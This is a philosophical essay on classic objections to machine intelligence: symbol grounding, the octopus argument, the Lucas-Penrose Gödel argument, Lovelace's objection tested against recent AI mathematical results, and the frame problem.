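Words in a book have meaning only because readers understand them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how the symbols in a machine could have meaning that doesn't depend on our understanding them. He compares the machine's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words, never to the things they refer to. Someone who already knew another language might still manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by using that language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad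 thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a mind made only of symbols would face the same task.

Harnad's solution is to tie a basic stock of symbols to the senses. To ground the word "horse", a system would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its eyes, to compare one view with another. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse them with, and attach the name to whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" were grounded, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw. Harnad suggests neural networks as a way to learn the features. Since he is proposing a better design for machines, the grounding problem as he describes it is an obstacle only to purely symbolic ones.

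A language model is a neural network that represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, but his question about how symbols get their meaning can also be asked about these vectors. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses this question, which the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the "vector grounding problem", and lists several things that "grounding" might mean. Referential grounding connects a word to what it is about in the world. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action, and relational grounding connects it to other words. To some extent, a word can have one kind of grounding without another. For example, a person blind from birth can use "red" to mean the colour without ever having seen it.

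### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models lack meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

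The octopus can make small talk without being found out. When A describes a coconut catapult she has made, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, that is, from the marks or sounds themselves.

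Searle's room always answers convincingly, but Bender and Koller's octopus eventually fails to, so their story suggests a limit on performance that Searle's doesn't. This is the weaker part of their argument. The octopus fails partly because it has read only two people's messages, which never mentioned bears. A language model has read a vast number of discussions of bears, sticks and weapons, and can give A fairly sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the model has only learned what such advice looks like. That may be true, but it repeats Searle's objection, and the advice may still save A's life.

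### How words might get their meaning

The first of several replies to the claim that a model's words mean nothing relies on the view that a word gets its meaning from its connections to the world, including connections through other people. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He was still talking about elms when he said "elm", because he had learned the word from a community in which some people could tell them apart. A language model also gets its words from that community, through what people have written. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state needs the right history to have real content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would exclude most machines, but apparently not one that acquired the history by learning.

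*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same dependence less charitably, as "epistemic parasitism". On this account, language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already grounded the text they learn from. The models add nothing to that grounding and detract from it when they make things up. This is plausible for a model that learns only from text. But Putnam also relied on botanists for the meanings of his words for trees, although he had seen trees himself. And if a machine can get around the problem, it may not need grounding of its own to match what people do with words.

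A second reply is to train models on more than text. Many models now also learn from images, and some control robots, so Bender and Koller's argument about form alone doesn't directly apply to them. This repeats the robot reply, and Searle would again say that a picture reaches the computer as more numbers. These systems do better by Harnad's theory, because learning which features of an image go with the word "horse" is much of what he asked for.

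The third reply is that text contains more information about the world than it seems to. You can draw a map from a chart of the distances between fifty cities, because only one arrangement of fifty points fits all the distances, apart from rotating or reflecting it. In the same way, a model might be able to recover a good deal of how things are arranged from the relations among words. On some theories, a concept gets its meaning from its place in such a network, so the concept of a kiwi would get its meaning partly from its links to "bird" and "flightless". But the chart doesn't show which way is north or, if the cities had unfamiliar names, where on Earth they are. Structure narrows down what the symbols could be about, but something else probably has to attach them to one part of the world and not another.

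### An experiment on grounding

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for such attachments inside models. They trained models from scratch on conversations with children, and gave each thing two separate symbols, one for the thing in the scene and one for the word in speech. At the start, nothing in a model linked the two symbols for a book. They tested whether it would learn to predict the spoken word "book" from the symbol for a book in the scene.

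The models learned this without being trained specifically to do it. Wu and colleagues then traced the connection through the network and tested which parts caused it. It was concentrated in the middle layers, where components called attention heads gathered information about the scene and used it to predict the word. They also found the connection in dialogues about images. It appeared in transformers (the design behind most language models) and state-space models, but not in one-directional LSTMs, an older design. So training on sequences of words doesn't produce the connection in every network.

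This is good evidence that a model can learn to connect words with information about a scene, and that its answers depend on the connection. It is less clear that the connection amounts to meaning. In the text version, the scene was itself made of symbols, so the model had in effect learned to translate one set of symbols into another, which the man in the Chinese room could also do. The image version comes closer to what Harnad wanted. Neither version would persuade Searle, and no experiment on a program's inner workings could, because he thinks no program is enough for understanding.

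### Behaving as if one knows the law

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) gives a version of Searle's complaint in response to the *Nature* commentary that credited existing systems with general intelligence. When a language model passes the bar exam, he writes, we should say only that it "behaves as if it knows the law". He thinks engineers have built these systems to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so it is circular to treat those signs as proof.

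Salvaggio blames functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That assumption is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists care about how a system produces its answers, and many of them would agree with Salvaggio that passing an exam isn't enough.

Salvaggio also makes a second claim, which is easy to confuse with the first. He says current systems don't even behave as if they know the law in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. A lawyer who cites nonexistent cases is a bad lawyer, whatever is going on in the lawyer's head. Better performance could refute this claim but not the first, because only this one is about performance.

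Salvaggio accepts that for some work it hardly matters whether a machine has an ability or only behaves as if it does. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. He contrasts this with a study of police brutality, and asks how a model could behave as if it had felt a baton on its back. But most people who study police brutality have not felt one either. They rely on the testimony of people who have, and a machine could do the same, though it could not give such testimony itself. Salvaggio doesn't claim that a machine with real knowledge is impossible. He says we need only agree that no such machine exists now.

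## Does Gödel's theorem put the mind beyond machines?

Unlike Searle's argument, the mathematical objection, third on Turing's list, puts a limit on what a machine can do. According to this objection, for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that people can recognise and the machine cannot. Its best-known defenders are the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who rely on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If they are right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

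### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a way of doing mathematics by rules alone. It has symbols, starting formulas called axioms, and rules for getting new formulas from old ones. A proof is a list of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it without using the meanings of the symbols. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, writes 1 as S(0), the successor of 0, and 2 as S(S(0)). Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we use the second axiom to turn S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0) + 0), and the first to turn that into S(S(0)).

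A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A system is complete if it proves or disproves every statement in its language. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, as the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, but Gödel showed that arithmetic does not.

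Let F be any formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write a formula of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F has no proof of G. In effect, G means "F does not prove this formula". He reasoned roughly as follows:

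1. Suppose F proves G. Checking a proof is simple arithmetic, so F can also prove that a proof of G exists.
2. But G denies that any such proof exists. So F has proved both G and its negation, and is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. That is just what G means. So if F is consistent, G is true.

This is the heart of the first incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind always misses some truths. (To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by choosing a different formula.)

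The second theorem comes from writing out this argument inside F. Its four steps are elementary enough for that, so F proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argues that these theorems prove that minds are not machines:

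1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only so many kinds of operation and so many built-in assumptions.
2. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. The machine then embodies a formal system, F, and the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of F.
3. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
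4. We can stand outside the system, follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

A machine that chooses at random among the steps its rules allow still cannot prove G, because no sequence of allowed steps proves it. An engineer could add G to the axioms, but the new system would have its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding one Gödel sentence after another would have one that the rule missed. Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine, and he then finds something it cannot do.

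The issue for him is whether minds and machines are the same, not whether people are better at mathematics. He expects machines to surpass us in most respects and admits that the question they fail on is trivial. A machine that matched us at everything except affirming its own Gödel sentence would be human-level for nearly every purpose, so his argument seems to count against human-like machine intelligence more than human-level machine intelligence. Still, if people can do something that no machine could ever do, that would be a barrier in principle, however small.

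### What we can see to be true

The argument fails at the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional statement as well as we can. To see that G is true, we would also have to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if some sound system F (one that proves only truths) captured our reasoning, we should expect to be able to prove that F's Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, but not that F is consistent. That seems to be our situation. F might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to think we could tell whether such a system was consistent by looking at it.

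We are confident that some simpler systems, including Peano arithmetic, are consistent, so we accept their Gödel sentences. But a computer working from the usual axioms of set theory can do the same for Peano arithmetic, because those axioms prove it consistent. Lucas needs a case where we can see that a system capturing *all* our mathematical reasoning is consistent.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what the argument does establish. Roughly, if I am a machine, I cannot prove both which machine I am and that it is consistent. This gives us little reason to think we are not machines, since none of us can discover our own program by introspection. As Chalmers points out, neuroscientists might one day tell us what that program is, but we would then be using information the system lacked when it worked alone.

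People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude that he lacks a mental power that others have. Turing made a related point in 1950. He called our success against any one machine a "petty triumph", because another machine might answer the question that the first could not. Lucas thought this irrelevant, since a single machine would have to match the mind. But no single person can assert every truth that others can, either.

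### Machines that change their minds

Lucas argues that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because we have to assume it to think at all and because we resolve to remove contradictions whenever we find them. He says Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system. He is right about the theorem, but if people may hold beliefs they cannot prove, machines should be allowed to as well.

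Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people are not willing to say just anything. He regarded our contradictions as mistakes, which we correct. He thought that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

Gödel's theorem does not show that the mind is beyond machines, because the theorem is about systems that never take back a conclusion. A machine could answer questions about whether a given program will run for ever by saying "yes" immediately, then running the program and changing its answer to "no" if the program stops. It would often be wrong at first, but it would change each answer at most once and always end up with the right one. Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no machine could answer all these questions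 correctly at the first attempt.

This machine can run a program that searches for a contradiction in a formal system F. The search never ends exactly when F is consistent. The machine therefore treats F as consistent unless it finds a contradiction, and it can use Gödel's conditional to assert G. If F is consistent, the machine will never have to withdraw G. So this machine, though an ordinary computer program, can correctly assert the Gödel sentence of any consistent formal system.

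The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to trouble. Lucas answered that the machine would have to follow rules for doing this, and that one could apply Gödel's method to those rules. But Gödel's theorem applies only if some program can list the beliefs that will survive revision. Fixed rules for revising beliefs do not guarantee that such a program exists, and there is none for Rogers's machine. A machine that answered more kinds of question in this way would have a blind spot about its own final beliefs, but we could see the truth there only if we knew that those beliefs were all correct, so the original gap would reappear.

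A machine that revises its conclusions cannot announce that it has finished revising them, and neither can we. Lucas concedes that we cannot be completely sure arithmetic is free of contradictions, and mathematicians once relied on an intuitive theory of sets that turned out to contain one. Turing anticipated this argument in a 1947 lecture. He said the theorems show that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but they do not settle how intelligent a machine might be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

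### Penrose's new argument

Penrose revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion, which is more careful than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) observed that none had disputed this. Chalmers accepts it, but points out that we might be using a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound.

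Penrose thinks this is far-fetched. He argues that if the algorithm consisted of axioms and rules, we ought to be able to see that each axiom was true and each rule valid. He also doubts that natural selection could have given us an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our remote ancestors, and suggests that it favoured a general capacity to understand. Chalmers replies that a simulation of the brain would look like a huge process that took in a statement and eventually output yes or no, rather than a list of axioms, and we might have no way of checking it. A general capacity to understand might itself be computational, so its usefulness to our ancestors does not favour Penrose's view.

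*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers found more challenging and which most commentators had overlooked. In outline:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the mathematical reasoning available to me.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. And since "I am F" is true by supposition, the larger system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F", is sound too.
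3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
5. This is a contradiction. So I am not F, whichever system F may be.

In this version, I infer that F is sound from the soundness of my own reasoning, without having to inspect F. Chalmers thinks this inference is the argument's mistake. He adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that unshakeable belief in one's own consistency leads to contradiction by itself. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, and knew what I believed, I would have contradictory beliefs. I am certain that my beliefs are not contradictory, so I conclude that I do not believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so now I do believe it. This reasoning does not assume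 that I am a computer, so when Penrose reaches a contradiction, he cannot simply attribute the contradiction to the supposition that he is F.

Penrose answered that a mind can safely trust itself if we consider only its verdicts that particular computations never stop. A Gödel sentence can be put in this form, but "I do not believe this sentence" cannot. This avoids Chalmers's paradox, but the argument must still reason about F′, which contains a statement about the reasoner. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions, which are known to produce paradoxes. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. It constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy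 works, but only because of a feature it calls pathological.

If our reasoning were not computable, the physics of the brain could not be computable either, and the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false. Penrose therefore looks for a new theory of quantum gravity, which would govern how quantum states collapse, and suggests that the brain uses this process in its microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Many physicists doubt that the quantum states he needs could last in a warm brain. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that they would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far faster than neurons fire, although Penrose's supporters dispute his assumptions. Penrose says he has other reasons for his physics, but without the argument from Gödel, there is little evidence that the brain does anything non-computable. Even if it does, engineers might still be able to build machines that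 use the same physics, as Chalmers suggested.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he considered an idealised human mind, one with unlimited time that makes no mistakes. He argued that either no machine can prove exactly the same mathematical statements as this mind, or there are mathematical truths that no human being could ever prove. Suppose that some machine does match the mind. The mind proves only truths, so the machine's system is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But the machine cannot prove that sentence, so the mind cannot either.

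Gödel believed the first alternative and rejected the second, but he did not think he could prove it. He expected a proof once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about notions that apply to themselves, which later caused problems for Penrose's argument. He did call the either-or statement a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner largely agrees. Koellner sets out axioms for truth, for provability in a formal system and for provability by the idealised mind, and shows that the either-or statement follows from them. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative does not. Since these axioms seem to include everything Lucas assumed, his kind of argument cannot succeed without a further premise. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) summarises the work of the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski, who also sides with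 Gödel and other leading logicians against Lucas and Penrose.

Koellner is also sceptical about the terms of the debate. The idealised mind is strange to compare with a machine, because real mathematicians die, get bored and make mistakes. Everything they have proved so far would fit in a finite list, and for any finite list there is a program that can print it. That program might be as unintelligent as Block's look-up table, but its existence shows that Gödel's theorem puts none of our actual mathematical achievements beyond machines. Even proving Gödel's first alternative would not show that machines cannot match real people.

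### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Recent work applies the same mathematics to AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They consider systems that may either answer a question or say "don't know", and define the properties like this:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
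- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

In the simplest case, the system A always replies, and gives the same reply to the same question. As in Turing's halting proof, we can write a program P that queries A about whether P will stop, runs for ever if the answer is "yes", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A can never answer "yes", because P would then run for ever, so P stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can work this out, but A can never give that answer. Retraining A to handle P does not help, because a new program can be built in the same way for which the retrained system has the same problem.

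Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results about planning and about finding a route through a network. One result applies even to questions that a computer could settle in a finite time. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that will not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, while A needs almost T steps to reach an answer. Letting the system answer with probabilities does not help if those have to be roughly right every time. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every possible machine.

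The people in the theorem have the advantage of trusting A. They can prove only that *if A is accurate*, P stops, and A may be able to prove that too. To conclude that P does stop, they have to trust that A is accurate, perhaps only because it has been right so far. If they are wrong about A, their proof that P stops fails. They also have the advantage that P does not depend on what they say.

A mathematician in A's place would do no better. Suppose a program displays the question "Will this program stop?" and waits up to a day for her answer. If she types "yes", it runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at the end of the day. If she never says anything false, she cannot type "yes", so the program will stop. Colleagues who trust her can work this out and tell one another. A second AI system that trusted the first could likewise answer the question about P. The theorem therefore distinguishes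 a reasoner from its observers, and either could be a person or a machine.

People do not meet the theorem's conditions. No mathematician is accurate in this sense, since they all make mistakes. No mathematician is a human-level reasoner by the theorem's definition either, because that requires some chance of solving every problem that anyone else can provably solve. A machine that matched a good mathematician on ordinary problems, and was occasionally wrong, would fail both definitions in the same ways but still be human-level in the usual sense.

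### Can a program recognise intelligence?

Rice's theorem, from 1953, bears on whether we can tell if a program is intelligent. It extends Turing's result about halting to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent.

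Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that they misapplied Rice's theorem. Intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well as on answers. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that took a year to reply to each question, and doubts that we would find it as intelligent, even if the replies were the same. Any program has slower equivalents that give identical outputs, so if speed matters, intelligence is not a property of inputs and outputs alone and Rice's theorem does not apply. Some properties that depend on more than inputs and outputs are easy to decide, such as how many internal states a Turing machine has, and others are undecidable. Fox concludes that nobody has shown whether intelligence is decidable, and that nobody can without a more exact definition of it. Somebody who judged intelligence purely by input and output could still use Rice's theorem.

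A proof that intelligence is undecidable would limit what we could find out about arbitrary programs, but we could still recognise particular intelligent ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, take results of this kind to rule out complete guarantees of security, and they assume throughout that intelligent behaviour is computable. Undecidability also would not suggest that intelligent programs don't exist. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet many programs do. If no program could be intelligent, then whether a program is intelligent would be decidable, because an algorithm that always answered "no" would always be right. So any proof from Rice's theorem that intelligence is undecidable must assume that some programs are intelligent.

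## Can a machine acquire common sense, bodily skill and originality?

Unlike the Gödel argument, which is about sentences that almost nobody needs to assert, three other objections are about things people do every day: having new ideas, seeing what matters in a situation and doing things with their hands. All three assume that a machine has only what its makers can put into words. People can't say exactly where their ideas come from, what common sense consists of or how they stay upright on a bicycle, so on this assumption they can't give a machine any of these abilities.

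### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing thought this was a fair conclusion from the evidence she had, but that it did not apply to all machines. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have originated anything that any other digital computer can.

Turing also considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from teaching or from well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought this variant mistakenly assumes, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately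 sees all its consequences. For example, every chess player knows the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. People can therefore still learn something new from a machine they built, even if it only works out consequences.

Turing's main answer was the learning machine, whose teachers needn't know how to do what it learns to do. He also hoped a machine could produce more than an occasional novelty. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a pile of atomic fuel. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a big enough one. He thought most human minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do that too.

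### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that makes a good test of Lovelace's objection, because the problem was old and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs. A grid with a spacing of one fifth of a unit gives more. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a step of three squares across and four up is also exactly one unit long, so most points have twelve partners and there are about 6n pairs. With well-chosen spacing, finer grids eventually exceed any fixed multiple of n, though the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n raised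 to that exponent once n was large enough.

An OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, which the nine of them verified. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that they published it on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and that the model was general-purpose rather than built for mathematics. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

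We can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The diagonal step in the example is then (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length exactly 1. The model used number systems with more and more dimensions, in which there are exponentially more such numbers as the dimension grows. It took a block of points from one of these systems and flattened it onto the plane so that any two points differing by one of these numbers were one unit apart. The guaranteed gain is tiny, but any fixed ε is enough to refute the conjecture. Alon and colleagues calculate an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the guaranteed number of pairs reaches ten times n only when n has more than 10³⁷ digits.

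Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients to earlier work in number theory, and other mathematicians had already used similar number systems to pack spheres and design codes. The new step was letting the dimension grow without limit in this problem. Alon and colleagues think most experts probably believed the conjecture, which may be why nobody had made the idea work. They also found that part of the model's argument was more complicated than necessary.

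Nobody could have ordered the model to carry out this proof, because nobody knew it. Most mathematicians combine existing ideas, so a critic who dismisses the proof for doing only that would have to accept that very little mathematics is original. Brute search is a much less plausible explanation for the unit distance proof, which is a general argument about infinitely many arrangements, than for the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a formula that refuted the conjecture in July 2026, and NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and other leading mathematicians confirmed the result. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was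 unimpressed, as saying that there are a lot of polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

The proof does not seem to have been a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that later found the same central approach without internet access, although the people running it already knew that the conjecture was false.

*Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) claimed that no existing machine could be creative without a human team, and suggested that creativity might be too social for a machine ever to manage alone. The first claim is no longer true, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of its proof in a single attempt, and people then helped to improve the presentation. The model learned from centuries of published work, as Erdős did. People chose the problem, so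 the result doesn't show that a machine can decide which questions are worth asking. Some people think that originality also requires caring about the question. That may be true of human-like originality, but the proof is new whether or not the model cared.

### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

Turing accepted the premise of the argument from informality, that no set of rules of conduct can cover every situation. If a traffic light shows red and green together, it may be safest to stop, but stopping may cause a difficulty that the rules don't cover. To show that people might still obey laws of behaviour, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its later replies from its earlier ones. The program followed exact rules, so our failure to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show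 that there are none.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, developed the point about informality into an attack on AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He mainly disputed the assumption that we can write down all knowledge as explicit facts and rules. A rule applies only in the right circumstances, and a second rule for recognising those circumstances will have exceptions too, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their background of habits, needs, bodily experience and culture makes some things stand out as relevant. Somebody betting on a horse usually considers its age and past results. But on a particular day the decisive fact might be that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, and no list could include every such fact.

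The most ambitious attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat started in 1984. After forty years it had 25 million entries, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a publisher's announcement of a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning. Denning says that even this was not enough to make expert systems into experts. According to American Scientist, the people who built those systems interviewed experts, who could not put much of what they knew into rules. Dreyfus was largely right about written rules. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that a machine might represent all knowledge formally even if people don't, and Dreyfus never proved that it couldn't.

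### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that arises even for very simple actions. They wanted a program to work out the effects of its actions by logic, and found that it was hard to tell the program what an action leaves unchanged. This is the frame problem. Suppose a household robot has the following information:

- The tray is in the kitchen.
- The book is on the tray, and it is in the kitchen.
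- The kitchen lamp is on.
- If the robot carries the tray to the hall, the tray will be in the hall.

When the robot carries the tray to the hall, the lamp stays on, but this doesn't follow from the list, which includes only what carrying the tray changes. A programmer could add a statement that carrying the tray doesn't affect the lamp, and do the same for every other action and each property it doesn't change. With 50 actions and 100 properties, that could take nearly 5,000 statements.

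One general rule would be easier: everything stays as it was unless the action is known to change it. The rule gives the right answer about the lamp. But it also implies that the book is still on the tray and still in the kitchen, which can't both be true now that the tray is in the hall. So the programmer has to add that things on a tray move with it, and then that they may not if the robot tips the tray.

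Logicians have largely solved the part of the problem that concerns how to record the effects of actions without writing too many statements. In a solution that Raymond Reiter published in 1991, each property has one statement that lists all the actions that can change it, so 100 properties need only 100 statements. Someone still has to know which actions to list for each property.

### Fodor's fridge

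Jerry Fodor, who had defended the robot reply to Searle, thought the frame problem was part of the much larger problem of how a mind can tell which of its beliefs are relevant to what it is doing without checking them all. Almost anything might be relevant to anything else. For example, the growth rings of old trees contain evidence about the Sun's past activity.

Fodor also thought we could not just assume that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A robot that kept track of this property would have to update its beliefs about everything whenever he switched the fridge on or off. The rule that most things don't change is therefore useful only to someone who already knows which properties to ignore.

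Fodor understood computation as a series of steps that each depend on the form of particular symbols. Relevance seems to depend on everything a person believes, so he doubted that computation could explain it. But people don't consider everything they believe, and they make mistakes such as putting the milk in the cupboard or forgetting their wedding anniversary. A human-level machine would only have to be about as good as we are at noticing what is relevant.

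### What learning changes

A language model learns what is relevant through training instead of being given a list. For each piece of a text, its attention heads use numbers adjusted in training to calculate how much weight to give each earlier piece. A text of 100,000 pieces has about five billion pairs to weigh, which modern hardware can handle. The model's general knowledge is spread across the same stored numbers that produce every answer, so it doesn't have to search that knowledge one belief at a time. Training does not favour keeping track of whether a particle is a "fridgeon", Jerry Fodor's term for any particle that exists while his fridge is on, because this doesn't help predict text.

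This answers part of Fodor's worry, because the result can depend on the whole text at once even though each step in the calculation is simple and local. It also means that nobody has to write down common sense, the task at which Cyc failed. A harder question is whether a model can apply what it learns from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.

Tests of causal reasoning bear on the frame problem, which is about what an action changes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models were close to perfect on questions about which things tend to occur together. They did worse on questions about what would happen if somebody intervened, or what would have happened if things had been different. They also did much worse when testers renamed the variables. Someone who understood why a switch controls a lamp would not be confused if the switch and lamp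 were called X and Y.

Learning therefore avoids the form of the frame problem that troubled McCarthy and Hayes, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. The remaining failures are evidence about particular systems, and nobody has proved that better training couldn't remove them. Dreyfus's claim that things matter to us because of our needs and bodies may well be true of human-like common sense. But a machine could notice that the jockey's quarrel is relevant without having anything to gain from the race.

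### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up what he called tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and the curve has to fit the speed and the angle of lean. For a steady turn,

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

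where r is the radius of the curve, v the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At twice the speed it is four times as large, about 58 metres. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and someone who had only memorised it would still fall off.

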